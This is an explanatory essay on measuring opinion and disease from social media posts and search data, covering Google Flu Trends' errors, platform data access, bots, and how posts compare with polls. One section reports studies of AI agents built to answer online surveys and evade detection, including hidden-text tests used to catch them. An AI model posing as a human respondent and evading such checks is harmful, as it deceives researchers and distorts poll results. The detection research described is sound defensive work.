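*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how Google built its system for estimating flu levels from searches. The researchers took the 50 million most common US searches and tested how well each one alone tracked the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in nine regions. They ranked the searches by their average match across the regions and added them together one at a time. The estimates were best with the top 45 searches and became much worse after the 81st, "oscar nominations", was added. Searches about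 high school basketball also made the top 100, because the basketball season coincides with flu season.

The final formula was

log-odds of a flu-related visit = *a* + *b* × log-odds of a flu-related search

where the log-odds of a share *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The average correlation with the official figures was 0.90 for the data used to fit the formula and 0.97 for 42 later weeks that the researchers had set aside. This was a better test than most measures built on posts have had. But all the data came from ordinary flu seasons, and the researchers warned that panic among healthy people during a pandemic might make the estimates too high.

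A flu pandemic began a few weeks after the Google Flu Trends paper appeared, and the system's estimates were far too low. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) calculated how far flu-like illness rose above its normal seasonal level in spring 2009. Google Flu Trends detected only 3% of that rise.

Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) looked for the cause in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia had made up 42% of the volume in the original formula, and people made fewer of them than expected during the 2009 pandemic. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures well. In September 2009, Google launched a new formula with about 160 searches, most of them about flu or its symptoms.

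For the first wave, the correlation was 0.29 with the old formula and 0.95 with the new one. This comparison favors the new formula because Google had fitted it to that wave. The 0.29 is also uncertain, because Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense news coverage, and Olson and colleagues found a much closer match in timing. The second wave is a fairer test, since most of it came after Google finished the new formula. For that wave, the new formula's root mean squared error was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old one.

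Google also replaced its published history with estimates from the new formula. In 2010, the chart therefore showed estimates that tracked the spring wave well, although the live system had missed it.

The new formula failed in the opposite direction in 2012–13. It put the peak three weeks late and at 10.6% of visits, when the official figure peaked at 6.1%. Its estimates still explained 90% of the variation in the official figures that season because they rose and fell at about the right times, so checking only the correlation would not have revealed the problem.

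In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019), Kandula and Shaman describe a 2014 study by David Lazer and colleagues as the most commonly cited analysis of these errors. Lazer's team found that Google Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, so a winter of alarming headlines couldn't be the whole explanation. They offered two other explanations, one of which was overfitting. With 50 million searches to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, some searches would fit the flu data by chance or because they were popular in winter.

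Google also kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, including treatments to people who had searched for flu. By early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu searches even when flu itself had not increased. Lazer's team found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the system's errors. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody outside Google could directly test whether the changes caused the errors because the company never published the 45 searches.

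The errors were also predictable, since overestimates usually came in consecutive weeks. Lazer's team used this pattern to correct the errors. Google Flu Trends alone had a mean absolute error of 0.49 points, compared with 0.31 for a projection from older official figures and 0.23 for the two combined.

Kandula and Shaman tested a similar correction using the official figures that were available at the time. Each week, they refitted a model to past data and used it to adjust Google's latest estimate. These are the root mean squared errors, in percentage points of visits:

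| Season | Forecast from official figures alone | Google Flu Trends | Google Flu Trends, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 2011–12 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 2012–13 | 0.66 | 2.40 | 0.79 |
| 2013–14 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 2014–15 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The correction removed most of the error in 2012–13, though official figures alone would still have been more accurate that season. In the other four seasons, the corrected estimates were the most accurate. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015 without giving a reason. Kandula and Shaman argue that critics had judged the system as a replacement for official surveillance, although its developers had proposed it as a supplement.

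The failure of Google Flu Trends doesn't show that every measure of this kind will fail. Broniatowski and colleagues' count of infection tweets ran live through the same 2012–13 season and tracked the official figures well. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Twitter* (2014), that not all big data projects had the problems of Google Flu Trends. But nobody ran the tweet count for as many years as Google Flu Trends, so it had fewer chances to fail.

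### Twitter after 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in 2023. That year the company also withdrew the free API that academic researchers had used, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

A change in who uses a platform can permanently shift a measure built on its posts. Suppose 500 supporters and 500 opponents of a president post on X, and 200 of the opponents leave for Bluesky. The president's support on X rises from 50% to 62.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Törnberg estimates that the party balance of political posts swung by about 50 points between 2020 and 2024, which suggests that something like this happened on a large scale. X changed owners during that period, but there were also a pandemic and two national elections,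 so it's hard to say how much of the swing the change of ownership caused.

Adding Bluesky to the measure doesn't restore the old series. Some people post on both platforms, so the researcher may count them twice. Others left X and stopped posting about politics anywhere. The researcher also has to decide how much weight to give each platform, and can't check that choice against the polls of 2012 or 2016 because there is no Bluesky data from those years.

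Losing access, by contrast, ends the series. Lee and colleagues' tweets end in December 2022, two months after Twitter's sale, so their results give little indication of how well JoblessBERT would work on X today. They describe it as a proof of concept that would have to adapt as platforms and access change, and suggest platforms could share anonymised signals with researchers.

Researchers could still pay for access. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that X charged $5,000 a month for one level of access. That is $60,000 a year, compared with the roughly $95,000 that Pew spent on the main cash incentives for its mail survey. Small samples, such as the thousand or so users in each PoSSUM poll, remain practical, but collecting billions of tweets to find rare disclosures of unemployment is much harder.

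### Researcher access in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law that puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) lets researchers ask these platforms for public data. Article 40(4) lets academic researchers ask a national regulator to approve them for access to data that aren't public.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing access to public data. X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, limited how much data researchers could collect and banned them from scraping (copying posts directly from web pages). On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this, which X has six months to carry out (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised free access, faster decisions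 and terms stating that its contract doesn't prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X didn't promise to refrain from blocking scrapers by technical means.

Researchers can also go to court. A Berlin ruling confirmed that they have a right to public data and can sue in the country where they are based, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*.

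The route to non-public data opened on 29 October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a talk that regulators had approved none by mid-September, according to the summary in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

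Even a fast process might not help someone who wants to replace a survey, because the law provides access for research on systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections. A study of fake accounts during a German campaign could qualify, but an estimate of the parties' vote shares probably wouldn't, and a measure of US unemployment would be even less likely to qualify.

Gaps in the data that platforms provide can also distort a measure tracked over a long period. Bekavac and Palmieri used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users around two elections, then requested the same posts through the companies' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts. On TikTok, 18 to 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts.

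Suppose 100 of every 1,000 posts are political, and that 40% of political posts and 18% of the others eventually disappear. If a researcher downloads a whole year at once, only 798 of every 1,000 posts from the older months will remain, and 60 of those, or 7.5%, will be political. For the last few days, the share will be nearly 10%, so interest in politics will seem to have jumped just before the download. Collecting posts every day avoids this, but only if access lasts all year and the rules stay the same. Meta has changed its definition of publicly available content three times since it launched its research tool, and each change could add or remove accounts throughout the data.

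Reddit has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties under the same rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

### Bots, campaigns and posts written by language models

Automated accounts affect a trend most when their share of the posts changes. If bots always wrote 10% of the posts and always favoured the same party, a formula fitted to polls would correct for most of the error. But people can create thousands of accounts shortly before an election, and a platform can delete thousands in a day. Either would shift the trend even if public opinion stayed the same.

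Any estimate of how many accounts are bots depends on the error rates of the software:

share flagged = detection rate × true share + false alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Scarano and colleagues' classifier labelled 17% of the people who retweeted election polls as likely bots. Suppose it detects 80% of bots. If it also wrongly flags 5% of real people, the true share of bots is (0.17 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 16%. If it wrongly flags 15%, the true share is 3%. A published bot share therefore means little unless we know how often the classifier wrongly flags real people on the same platform and in the same language.

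The same formula applies to posts written by language models, but the detection rate is likely to fall as the models improve. Suppose the true share of these posts doubles from 10% to 20% while the detection rate halves from 90% to 45%, and the false alarm rate stays at 2%. The detector flags 10.8% of all posts at first and 10.6% later, so a researcher would see no growth. Researchers can check the false alarm rate by running the detector on posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because nearly everything it flags there is a false alarm.

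A post written by a language model may still express a real person's opinion or report a real event. Someone who has lost a job might ask a chatbot to word the announcement instead of typing "needa job" themselves. Removing such posts would lose real disclosures, perhaps mostly from people writing in a second language, but keeping them could distort a tone score if chatbots make complaints more polite. Fake accounts that announce invented job losses are a more serious problem because their posts can look exactly like real disclosures. A better text classifier can't solve that, so researchers need evidence about the account, such as its age and past activity.

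People have more reason to create such accounts once a measure influences decisions. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that the more an indicator is used to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. Lazer's team described how campaigns and companies tried to get their candidates or products trending on Twitter because they knew journalists were watching. Similarly, if a hedge fund trades on the mood of tweets, other traders have a reason to fake that mood.

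Measures based on rare posts are especially easy to manipulate. If 10 million users are active in a week and 100 per million disclose being unemployed, the index rests on 1,000 people. Another 500 accounts posting "I just lost my job" would raise it by half. Adding 500 false claims to the official count of unemployment claims would require committing fraud 500 times and would hardly change a weekly total of more than 200,000. A small group of very active supporters can also inflate a measure without using bots, as AfD supporters did in Germany in 2013.

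### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers can refit the formula as new official figures arrive, as Kandula and Shaman did. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also used a constantly updated model. Adding Google Flu Trends to past official figures reduced the model's error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data went into each fit.

Fitting a formula to more past data makes its weights more certain, but the formula adapts more slowly when people change how they post. Suppose they start posting differently in January. By July, only 12.5% of the data in a formula fitted to the last four years of weekly data comes from the new period. A formula fitted to the last 26 weeks uses only new data, but it has an eighth as much, so its weights are nearly three times as uncertain. The Michigan index of job losses adapted even more slowly because each weekly refit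 used all the data so far. This may help explain why the index diverged despite the refitting.

Refitting also requires the survey or official count to continue, so it can't save its full cost. The gain may be small where official data are already good. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* (2019) found only limited gains for flu forecasts.

A simple way to detect a failing measure could be an alarm that goes off when eight weekly estimates in a row miss in the same direction. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely and independent, any given eight weeks would set it off less than 1% of the time. Google Flu Trends would have triggered it long before the winter of 2012. Real errors tend to persist from week to week, so false alarms would be more common, and someone would have to investigate each one. The alarm also needs a frequent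 benchmark, such as the official flu figures published every week. Election forecasters may wait four years for a result to check their estimates against.

Publishing the search words, dates and formula in advance stops researchers from choosing whatever fits the result. But fixed rules go out of date, and researchers who notice a new slang term halfway through a test can't add it. They can avoid part of this problem by also deciding in advance how and when they will refit the formula. Publishing the rules also tells manipulators which words to use. Google kept its searches secret, which made manipulation harder but also kept outsiders from finding the cause of the errors. Researchers could instead deposit the rules with an independent body and publish them after the test.

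When a platform or formula changes, researchers can run the old and new versions together for several months and rescale the new one to match. If the old index averages 100 during the overlap and the new one averages 80, they multiply the new one by 1.25. This means paying for two data collections, and it works only if the ratio stays the same afterwards. It isn't possible when a company cuts off access without much notice. Researchers should also keep every estimate as first published, so that later revisions can't hide a failure like the one in spring 2009.

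Following a fixed set of accounts keeps out newly created bots, but not old accounts that someone has bought or hacked. Members also gradually stop posting, and replacing them means deciding again who belongs in the sample. Survey panels have the same problem, but their managers can ask new members who they are.

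## How do posts compare with polls?

Polls make mistakes too. In the US midterms of November 2026, polling averages understated the Democrats' margin by a mean of about 4 points across 27 races, and people who run online surveys now have to check that their respondents aren't language models. But pollsters know what they asked and whom they tried to reach, while researchers who use posts have to infer both. To compare the two fairly, researchers would publish forecasts from posts before each of several elections and test them against polls. They would also test whether adding posts makes a poll-based forecast more accurate, since a measure that is much worse than polls on its own can still improve the forecast.

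### Answering a question and writing a post

*Social Media Analyses for Social Measurement* (Schober, Pasek and colleagues, 2016) describes three main differences between surveys and posts: what people think they are doing, what kind of data they produce, and the practical and ethical issues in using those data. Survey respondents answer set questions at a time the researcher chose, while people who post choose their own topic, timing and audience.

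Suppose a voter mildly disapproves of the president. In a poll, her answer counts as much as a furious voter's, but she may never post about it. If she does post, she may write about the president's family or golf, whereas the standard approval question is about how the president is handling the job.

*Measuring relative opinion from location-based social media* argues that posts avoid the prompting and framing effects of survey questions, which is an advantage over polls. But platforms steer people too, for example by listing trending topics or offering a "like" button but no "dislike" button.

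The audience also affects what people post. Pew Research Center (2014) asked Americans how willing they were to discuss Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance. Both in person and online, people were more willing to share their views if they thought their audience agreed. Those who thought their coworkers agreed with them were about three times as likely to say they would join a conversation about the leaks at work.

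Posts can also raise points that researchers didn't think to ask about. In *Exploring new ways of using Twitter content to augment survey data* (2022), Schober describes reading samples of a few hundred tweets about the 2020 US census, much as one would read a focus group transcript. Some tweets objected to how census counts would affect the distribution of seats in Congress, a concern that hadn't been prominent in the Census Bureau's focus groups. *Using Data from Reddit, Public Deliberation, and Surveys to Measure Public Opinion* found that Reddit posts about self-driving vehicles revealed the views of people with specialised knowledge. Neither set of posts shows how common a view is. For example, one user's message, forwarded many times, accounted for 5,469 of the census tweets.

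### Could posts summarise a wider conversation?

Schober and colleagues suggest that posts might track public opinion even if the people posting don't resemble the population. This could happen if posts summarise a wider conversation that surveys also measure. Similarly, asking voters who they expect to win can predict an election better than asking how they will vote, according to the University of Michigan article on the research. One likely reason is that people also know something about how their friends and neighbours will vote.

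Suppose half the population supports a policy, but 70% of the people who post do. If their posts reflect what they hear from others, and they hear from a cross-section of the population, 50% of the posts will be favourable despite the skewed mix of people posting. But if 80% of what each person hears comes from people who agree with them, the favourable share will be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%, and 12 of the 20 percentage points of bias will remain.

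The argument works only if people hear a wide range of views, pass them on in roughly the right proportions, and do both consistently over time. The Pew findings and Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* (2023) cast doubt on the second condition. In the Dartmouth piece, researcher Soroush Vosoughi points out that even if everyone were on Twitter, people would join only the discussions that interested them or that they felt comfortable having in public.

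Tweets about Obama contained almost no information about how his approval changed within a year. Pasek and colleagues considered the possibility that tweets reflect what society as a whole is discussing, in which case the mix of users would matter little. The Obama tweets are a good test of this idea because the president is a very likely subject of national conversation. They may have summarised such a conversation, but if so, it wasn't mainly about whether he was doing his job well.

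Schober's team tried to predict when posts and surveys would agree. They expected a match if the survey answers really changed over time, the posts were about the same thing as the question, and the measure taken from the posts suited the question. For instance, the number of tweets might track how many people had heard about the census, while their tone might track whether people trusted it. The team compared 3.5 million census tweets from January to September 2020 with a daily survey of about 300 households, using comovement, the share of changes in which both moved in the same direction.

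| Measure | Questions with a match, all tweets | Questions with a match, relevant tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tweets | 9 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Tone of tweets | 8 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

These counts include matches that were only marginally significant. If that means the usual 10% level, about two of 24 unrelated questions would match by chance, so the tweets probably contained some information. But keeping only the tweets relevant to each question produced fewer matches, when it should have produced more. The smaller samples may have been noisier. Alternatively, census advertising and news may have changed both the tweets and the survey answers, without the tweets expressing the opinions the survey asked about. Schober concluded that predicting which questions would match seemed possible but took a lot of work and judgement.

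### Where do errors come from?

Survey researchers use a framework called total survey error, which lists the ways an estimate can go wrong at each step. Hsieh and Murphy, in *Total Twitter Error*, applied this approach to opinion measures built from tweets. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, extended it to online platforms in general. Here are the main errors, somewhat simplified:

| Source of error | In a survey | In posts |
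|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Some people aren't on the list from which the sample comes | Some people don't use the platform, while companies and bots do |
| Selection | Chance affects who is in the sample, and some people refuse to answer | Some users never post about the topic, or the search misses them |
| Measurement | People misunderstand the question or hide their views | The post is about something else, or the platform and audience influence what people write |
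| Processing | Staff or software misclassify written answers | Software misjudges the text or the author's traits |
| Adjustment | The weights leave out a trait that matters | The weights also rely on guesses about who is posting |

When researchers search for posts by keyword, their choice of words affects both what they measure and whom they count. Sen and colleagues give the example of searching for "Trump" to find what people think of the president. The search also returns remarks about Melania Trump and playing a trump card, and it misses people who write "the president" or "Donald". If younger people are more likely to use other names, the search will leave out many of them. A badly worded survey question may distort people's answers, but it doesn't usually change who is in the sample.

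A researcher can discard irrelevant posts later, but must repeat the search to recover missing ones. Searches also go out of date. Sen and colleagues cite Zeynep Tufekci's finding that people often stop using a hashtag while still discussing the subject, so a count of that hashtag would wrongly suggest that they had lost interest.

Pollsters can measure some of their errors directly. They know how many people refused to answer, and they can calculate the error due to chance. They can also test the effect of wording by giving two random halves of a sample differently worded questions. Researchers who use posts usually don't know how many people had an opinion but didn't post it.

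Amaya, Bach and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these errors in *Measuring the Strength of Attitudes in Social Media Data* by comparing Reddit posts with the European Social Survey on six subjects, including immigration and climate change. The survey answers leaned towards liberal views, while the scores from Reddit clustered around the centre. The people posting may have been more moderate, but the scoring could also produce this pattern. A survey respondent can choose the end of a scale, whereas software may give a middling score to a post that says little about how strongly its author feels.

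### How accurate are polls?

Election polls in 2024 were fairly accurate by historical standards. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) reviewed 611 US polls from the last two weeks of the campaign. On average, they missed the margin between the two main candidates by 3.3 points. National presidential polls missed by 2.6 points and state presidential polls by 3.0, the smallest average error for state polls in a presidential year since 1944.

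An error on the margin is about twice the error on each candidate's share. If a poll has a race at 50–50 and the result is 52–48, it has missed each share by 2 points and the margin by 4. An error of 3.3 points on the margin is therefore about 1.7 points per candidate. By comparison, the most accurate Twitter measure in Germany in 2013 missed by more than 7 points per party.

Chance causes much of a single poll's error. In a close race between two candidates, a perfectly random poll of 1,000 voters would miss the margin by an average of about 2.5 points. Averaging many polls removes most of this chance error, but not errors that the polls share.

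To find shared errors, analysts calculate the average signed error, which keeps the direction of each miss. If one poll is 4 points too favourable to the Democrats and another is 4 points too favourable to the Republicans, the average signed error is zero, although the average size of the misses is 4. These are the figures for recent US elections:

| Year | Average size of the error on the margin (points) | Average signed error (points) |
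|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.2 | 3.1 too Democratic |
| 2018 | – | 0.1 too Democratic |
| 2020 | 5.3 | 4.6 too Democratic |
| 2022 | – | 0.6 too Republican |
| 2024 | 3.3 | 2.7 too Democratic |
| 2026 | – | About 4 too Republican |

The figures up to 2024 are AAPOR's and describe individual polls. The 2026 figure comes from Pew's analysis of polling averages in 27 Senate and governors' races, so it isn't strictly comparable. FingerLakes1.com's *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026) gives the numbers from Pew's first version, which used incomplete results. Democrats beat their polling averages by at least 2 points in 23 of the 27 races, and the misses ranged from under half a point to about 9 points. Keeter (2026) updated *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* when counting was nearly complete, and still concluded that the polls got the direction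 of the election right but understated the Democrats' advantage.

The national figures had a similar error. *How the US pollsters got the midterms so wrong* (Kellner, 2026) compares an average Democratic lead of 9 points in the polls with an actual lead of 13. Kellner attributes about half of this 4-point difference to voters under 30, who favoured the Democrats by 41 points when the main polls had suggested about 20, and another 2 points to Black and Hispanic voters. These two contributions probably overlap, because many young voters are Black or Hispanic.

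Keeter also reports that Democratic supporters were more willing to take surveys, which by itself should have made the polls too favourable to the Democrats. Pollsters may have over-corrected for this, after underestimating Republicans in three presidential elections in a row. Pew said in its first analysis that it was too early to know.

### Language models that answer surveys

Surveys also face a newer problem from AI. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that Westwood, a political scientist, built an AI agent that could complete online surveys with coherent answers and evade nearly all existing detection methods. His work doesn't show how often AI agents answer surveys in practice.

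Researchers disagree about how often AI chatbots answer online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human. On a thirteenth platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), it flagged 16% of 400 responses. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, which outside researchers can't examine.

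Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published tests for detecting AI agents that answer surveys. The tests look for signs such as unnatural typing and obedience to instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. Some of those who failed online may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

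An agent designed with full knowledge of the tests passed them every time. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. It would lose money on each survey, but someone who wanted to influence a political poll might still use it. If 60 of a poll's 1,000 respondents were agents that all favoured one candidate, and the real respondents were evenly split, the candidate's share would rise from 50% to 53%, at a cost of about $374.

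Getting 60 fake people onto the panel would be the hard part. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that checks members' devices and compares their answers over time. Two of the five authors have ties to Prolific, but the distinction is reasonable. A panel like Pew's is even harder to get onto because it selects addresses at random and turns volunteers away, although a genuine member could still have a chatbot answer for them. Social media has much weaker protection because anyone can open an account and post.

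### What would a fair test look like?

Researchers have often tested posts on elections that were already over and compared them with weak alternatives. A fair test would follow these rules:

1. Researchers publish the forecast before the result, and agree to report it however badly it does.
2. They fix the search words, dates, software and formula in advance. If they plan to update any of these, they also fix when and how.
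3. They include every party on the ballot. A rule based on the previous election would leave out a new party, such as the AfD in 2013.
4. They repeat the test over several elections, or several flu seasons.
5. They compare the forecast with the latest poll, the previous result and a projection from past values, using only what was available on the day of the forecast.

Researchers also need to disclose enough detail for others to check their work. *Disclosure Standards for Social Media and Generative Artificial Intelligence Research* (Kostygina et al., 2023) links such disclosure to data quality and reproducibility.

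Posts need to be tested against polls in several elections, not just in many races on the same day, because polls can miss in the same direction in most races at once. In 2026, they did so in nearly all of Pew's 27 races. A method that happened to lean Democratic that year would have beaten the polls in most of those races, but this would be closer to one success than to 27. Even if posts and polls were equally accurate, posts would beat polls in five elections out of five about 3% of the time (1/32). A convincing result would therefore require posts to beat polls in at least about five elections, without losing any.

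The test should also use the size of the errors, not the number of winners picked correctly. The 2024 polls had small errors, but because many of the races were very close, they picked the winner only 70% of the time, the lowest rate in Silver Bulletin's records since 1998 (*So, how did the polls do in 2024?*).

### How much do posts add to polls?

Few people would have to choose between posts and polls, because most important elections already have polls. A forecaster usually needs to know whether adding posts would reduce the error. Here is an invented example, in which the forecaster decided beforehand to use

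combined forecast = 0.8 × polls + 0.2 × posts

| Election | Result (%) | Polls (%) | Posts (%) | Combined (%) | Polls' miss | Combined miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50 | 58 | 51.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 47 | 49 | 41 | 47.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 50 | 51 | 55 | 51.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 54 | 51 | 56 | 52.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 49 | 51 | 54 | 51.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Average | | | | | 2.0 | 1.44 |

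The gain is the share of the polls' error that posts remove:

gain = 1 − combined error / polls' error = 1 − 1.44 / 2.0 = 28%

Posts alone missed by an average of 4.8 points, more than twice as much as the polls, but adding them to the polls still improved the forecast. In elections 1, 2 and 4, the posts and polls were wrong in opposite directions, so their errors partly cancelled. But the combined forecast was more accurate than the polls alone in only three of the five elections, which would happen by luck at least half the time.

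If neither source leans consistently to one side, the best weight for posts depends on the typical size of each source's error and on how far the errors move together:

weight on posts = (*P*² − *rPS*) / (*P*² + *S*² − 2*rPS*)

Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 2 points for polls (*P*) and 5 points for posts (*S*), and let *r* be the correlation between the two sets of errors. If the errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), the best weight for posts in a combined estimate is 14%, and adding them reduces the polls' typical error by 7%. If *r* is −0.4, the reduction is 25%. If *r* is 0.4, the best weight for posts is zero, so adding them doesn't reduce the error.

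The errors in polls and posts could easily be positively correlated, for example if a party's supporters are discouraged and neither answer polls nor post. A negative correlation is more useful, but only if it lasts. The correction that Scarano and colleagues suggested, based on Twitter polls from 2016 and 2020, would move ordinary polls towards the Republicans. In 2026 that would have increased the error, because the polls already favoured them too much.

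Other online data can also improve models that already use surveys. Schober describes a study by Smith and Gustafson of 100 US Senate races. A model based on polls and facts such as incumbency fitted the results better when it included the number of visits to candidates' Wikipedia pages, though a better fit to past races doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Symitsi and colleagues found that employees' Glassdoor ratings of their companies' prospects improved predictions of household spending based on consumer surveys. *A systematic literature review of how and whether social media data can complement traditional survey data* also favours combining posts with surveys, because posts alone usually give incomplete and imprecise information.

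### Speed, cost and local detail

Posts have the biggest speed advantage over polls when something unexpected happens. Pollsters can ask about a disaster only afterwards, when people may have forgotten how they first reacted, while posts record reactions as events unfold. Diaz and colleagues note that analysts can also use posts to separate the effects of different moments within one event, such as a debate, which a poll taken over four days can't do.

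Posts have less of a cost advantage over polls than they seem to. They may be cheap to collect, but preparing them for analysis can take a lot of time, and Schober says the better methods need substantial computing infrastructure and advanced skills. Most of these costs are fixed, so the cost per estimate falls if researchers produce estimates daily, whereas each new poll requires new interviews.

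National polls give poor local estimates. A poll of 1,000 people averages only 20 per US state, which gives a margin of error of about ±22 points. Pollsters can run separate state polls, but AAPOR found that in 2024 most of these were in seven swing states. Millions of posts could provide far more data for the other states if researchers knew where the users lived. Many users don't say, and Sen and colleagues note that some groups are less willing than others to reveal their location.

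### Consent and privacy

People who take a survey know they are taking part in research and can refuse to answer any question, but people who post usually can't refuse because they don't know about the study. Fiesler and Proferes (2018) say in *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* that most researchers who use collections of tweets don't ask the users for consent or notify them. Twitter's privacy policy mentioned that academics might use tweets, but few users are likely to have taken that as consent to a particular study.

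Software can also infer things that people chose not to reveal. A survey respondent can decline to give her income or ethnicity, but a researcher may estimate both from her name, photograph and posts. She won't know about the estimate, so she can't correct it. Quoting a post word for word can also identify its author, since anyone can search for the text.

Pollsters normally promise to keep answers confidential and publish only totals. Researchers can do the same with posts, but Sen and colleagues warn that others may sometimes still be able to work out who is in a dataset, and that describing methods in more detail could make this easier. The openness needed for a fair test can therefore conflict with privacy. Researchers can reduce this conflict by publishing their code and daily totals but not the posts.

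Asking for consent would solve part of the problem but remove some of the advantages of posts. Only a moderate proportion of survey respondents agree to let researchers link their accounts to their answers, according to Pasek and colleagues. A study limited to people who agree would have nonresponse, as surveys do, and those people might post differently once they knew researchers were reading.
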